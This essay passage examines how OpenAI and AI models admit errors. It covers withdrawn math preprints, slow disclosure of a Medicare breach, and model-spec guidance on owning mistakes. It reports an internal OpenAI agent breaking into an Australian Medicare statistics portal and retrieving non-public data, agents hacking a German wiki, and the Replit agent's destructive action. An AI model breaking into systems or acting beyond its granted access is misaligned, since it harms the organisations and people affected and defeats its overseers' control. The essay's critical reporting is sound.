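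OpenAI showed in October 2026 how quickly a company can admit a mistake. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts in which an internal model had solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. The next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), it withdrew three of them because of a mistaken plus or minus sign. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* adds that each withdrawn paper carried a notice explaining the gap and that OpenAI had revised 14 others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, expected people to find more errors.

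This was a good admission because OpenAI said exactly what the error was and which papers it affected, and withdrew them within a day. But it was an easy one to make, because anyone who understood the proofs could find the mistake, nobody had been harmed, and 719 manuscripts remained.

OpenAI was much slower to tell Australia about a more embarrassing error. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It failed to get non-public data from one agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. After reviewing billions of runs, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September,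 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after documenting it, the company emailed an address where the public can report security flaws.

The email described a "security vulnerability" and said that a model had "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions", which is how a security researcher reports a weakness in somebody else's system. OpenAI did disclose that the model had read internal files and created a test file, and said it had found no sign of access to patients' records. But it presented the break-in mainly as a fault in the server, when its own agent had also done something wrong.

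Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long" and called the manner of the notice unacceptable. OpenAI replied that it had notified the organisations and was providing technical information. The government was also slow, as its staff took about a day and a half to open the email and the prime minister's office did not hear of it for nine days. OpenAI could not have reported in June what it found only in August. Its failure to notice the breach for weeks was a monitoring fault, but the further month before the email is harder to excuse.

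In another case, OpenAI's agents hacked a German wiki. Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again* reports that the company's leaders appear to have known about it for weeks before saying anything in public. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was preparing a framework for reporting such incidents. A later Fortune article, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 published cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. Publishing these cases exposes the company to criticism and lets other developers learn from them. But because of the delays, people outside OpenAI could not take precautions in the meantime.

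Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure has limits and that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. Besant and Ambedkar made a similar complaint about Gandhi, who chose which errors to confess. A company that chooses which errors to disclose can publish dozens of minor cases and leave out the one that matters most, and outsiders will have no way to tell.

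Deadlines set in advance take some of that choice away. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI has also signed a voluntary code that allows five days to report cybersecurity incidents and fifteen to report serious harm. Insurance Business points out that these deadlines depend on when the clock starts. If Australia had had a five-day rule running from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 17 August, more than three weeks before it did.

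### Owning a mistake without self-reproach

OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026 asks a model to be truthful about what it does as well as what it knows, which would cover an agent's report on its own work. The 2025 edition told models to say explicitly when they could not carry out an instruction, and to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a file or sending an email. The Replit agent, which another company made, would have done better if it had followed both rules.

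In the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to care about the consequences of its mistakes, take ownership of them, and try to learn from them as a mature adult would. It adds that Claude can do this without excessive anxiety, self-flagellation or perfectionism. Learning is partly Anthropic's task, because a model that keeps nothing from a conversation can't learn from a mistake it made there unless the company uses that mistake in later training.

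A model's admission should match the seriousness of its mistake, though Gandhi, who thought people should magnify their own faults, would probably have found this too gentle. If a model calls a misspelt name and a deleted database equally catastrophic, users can't tell from its words which one needs attention. Long apologies also take up the user's time and may lead him to reassure the model when he should be checking the damage. A model that has given the wrong year for the Rajkot fast need only say that the year was wrong, give the right one, and correct anything it based on the wrong year.
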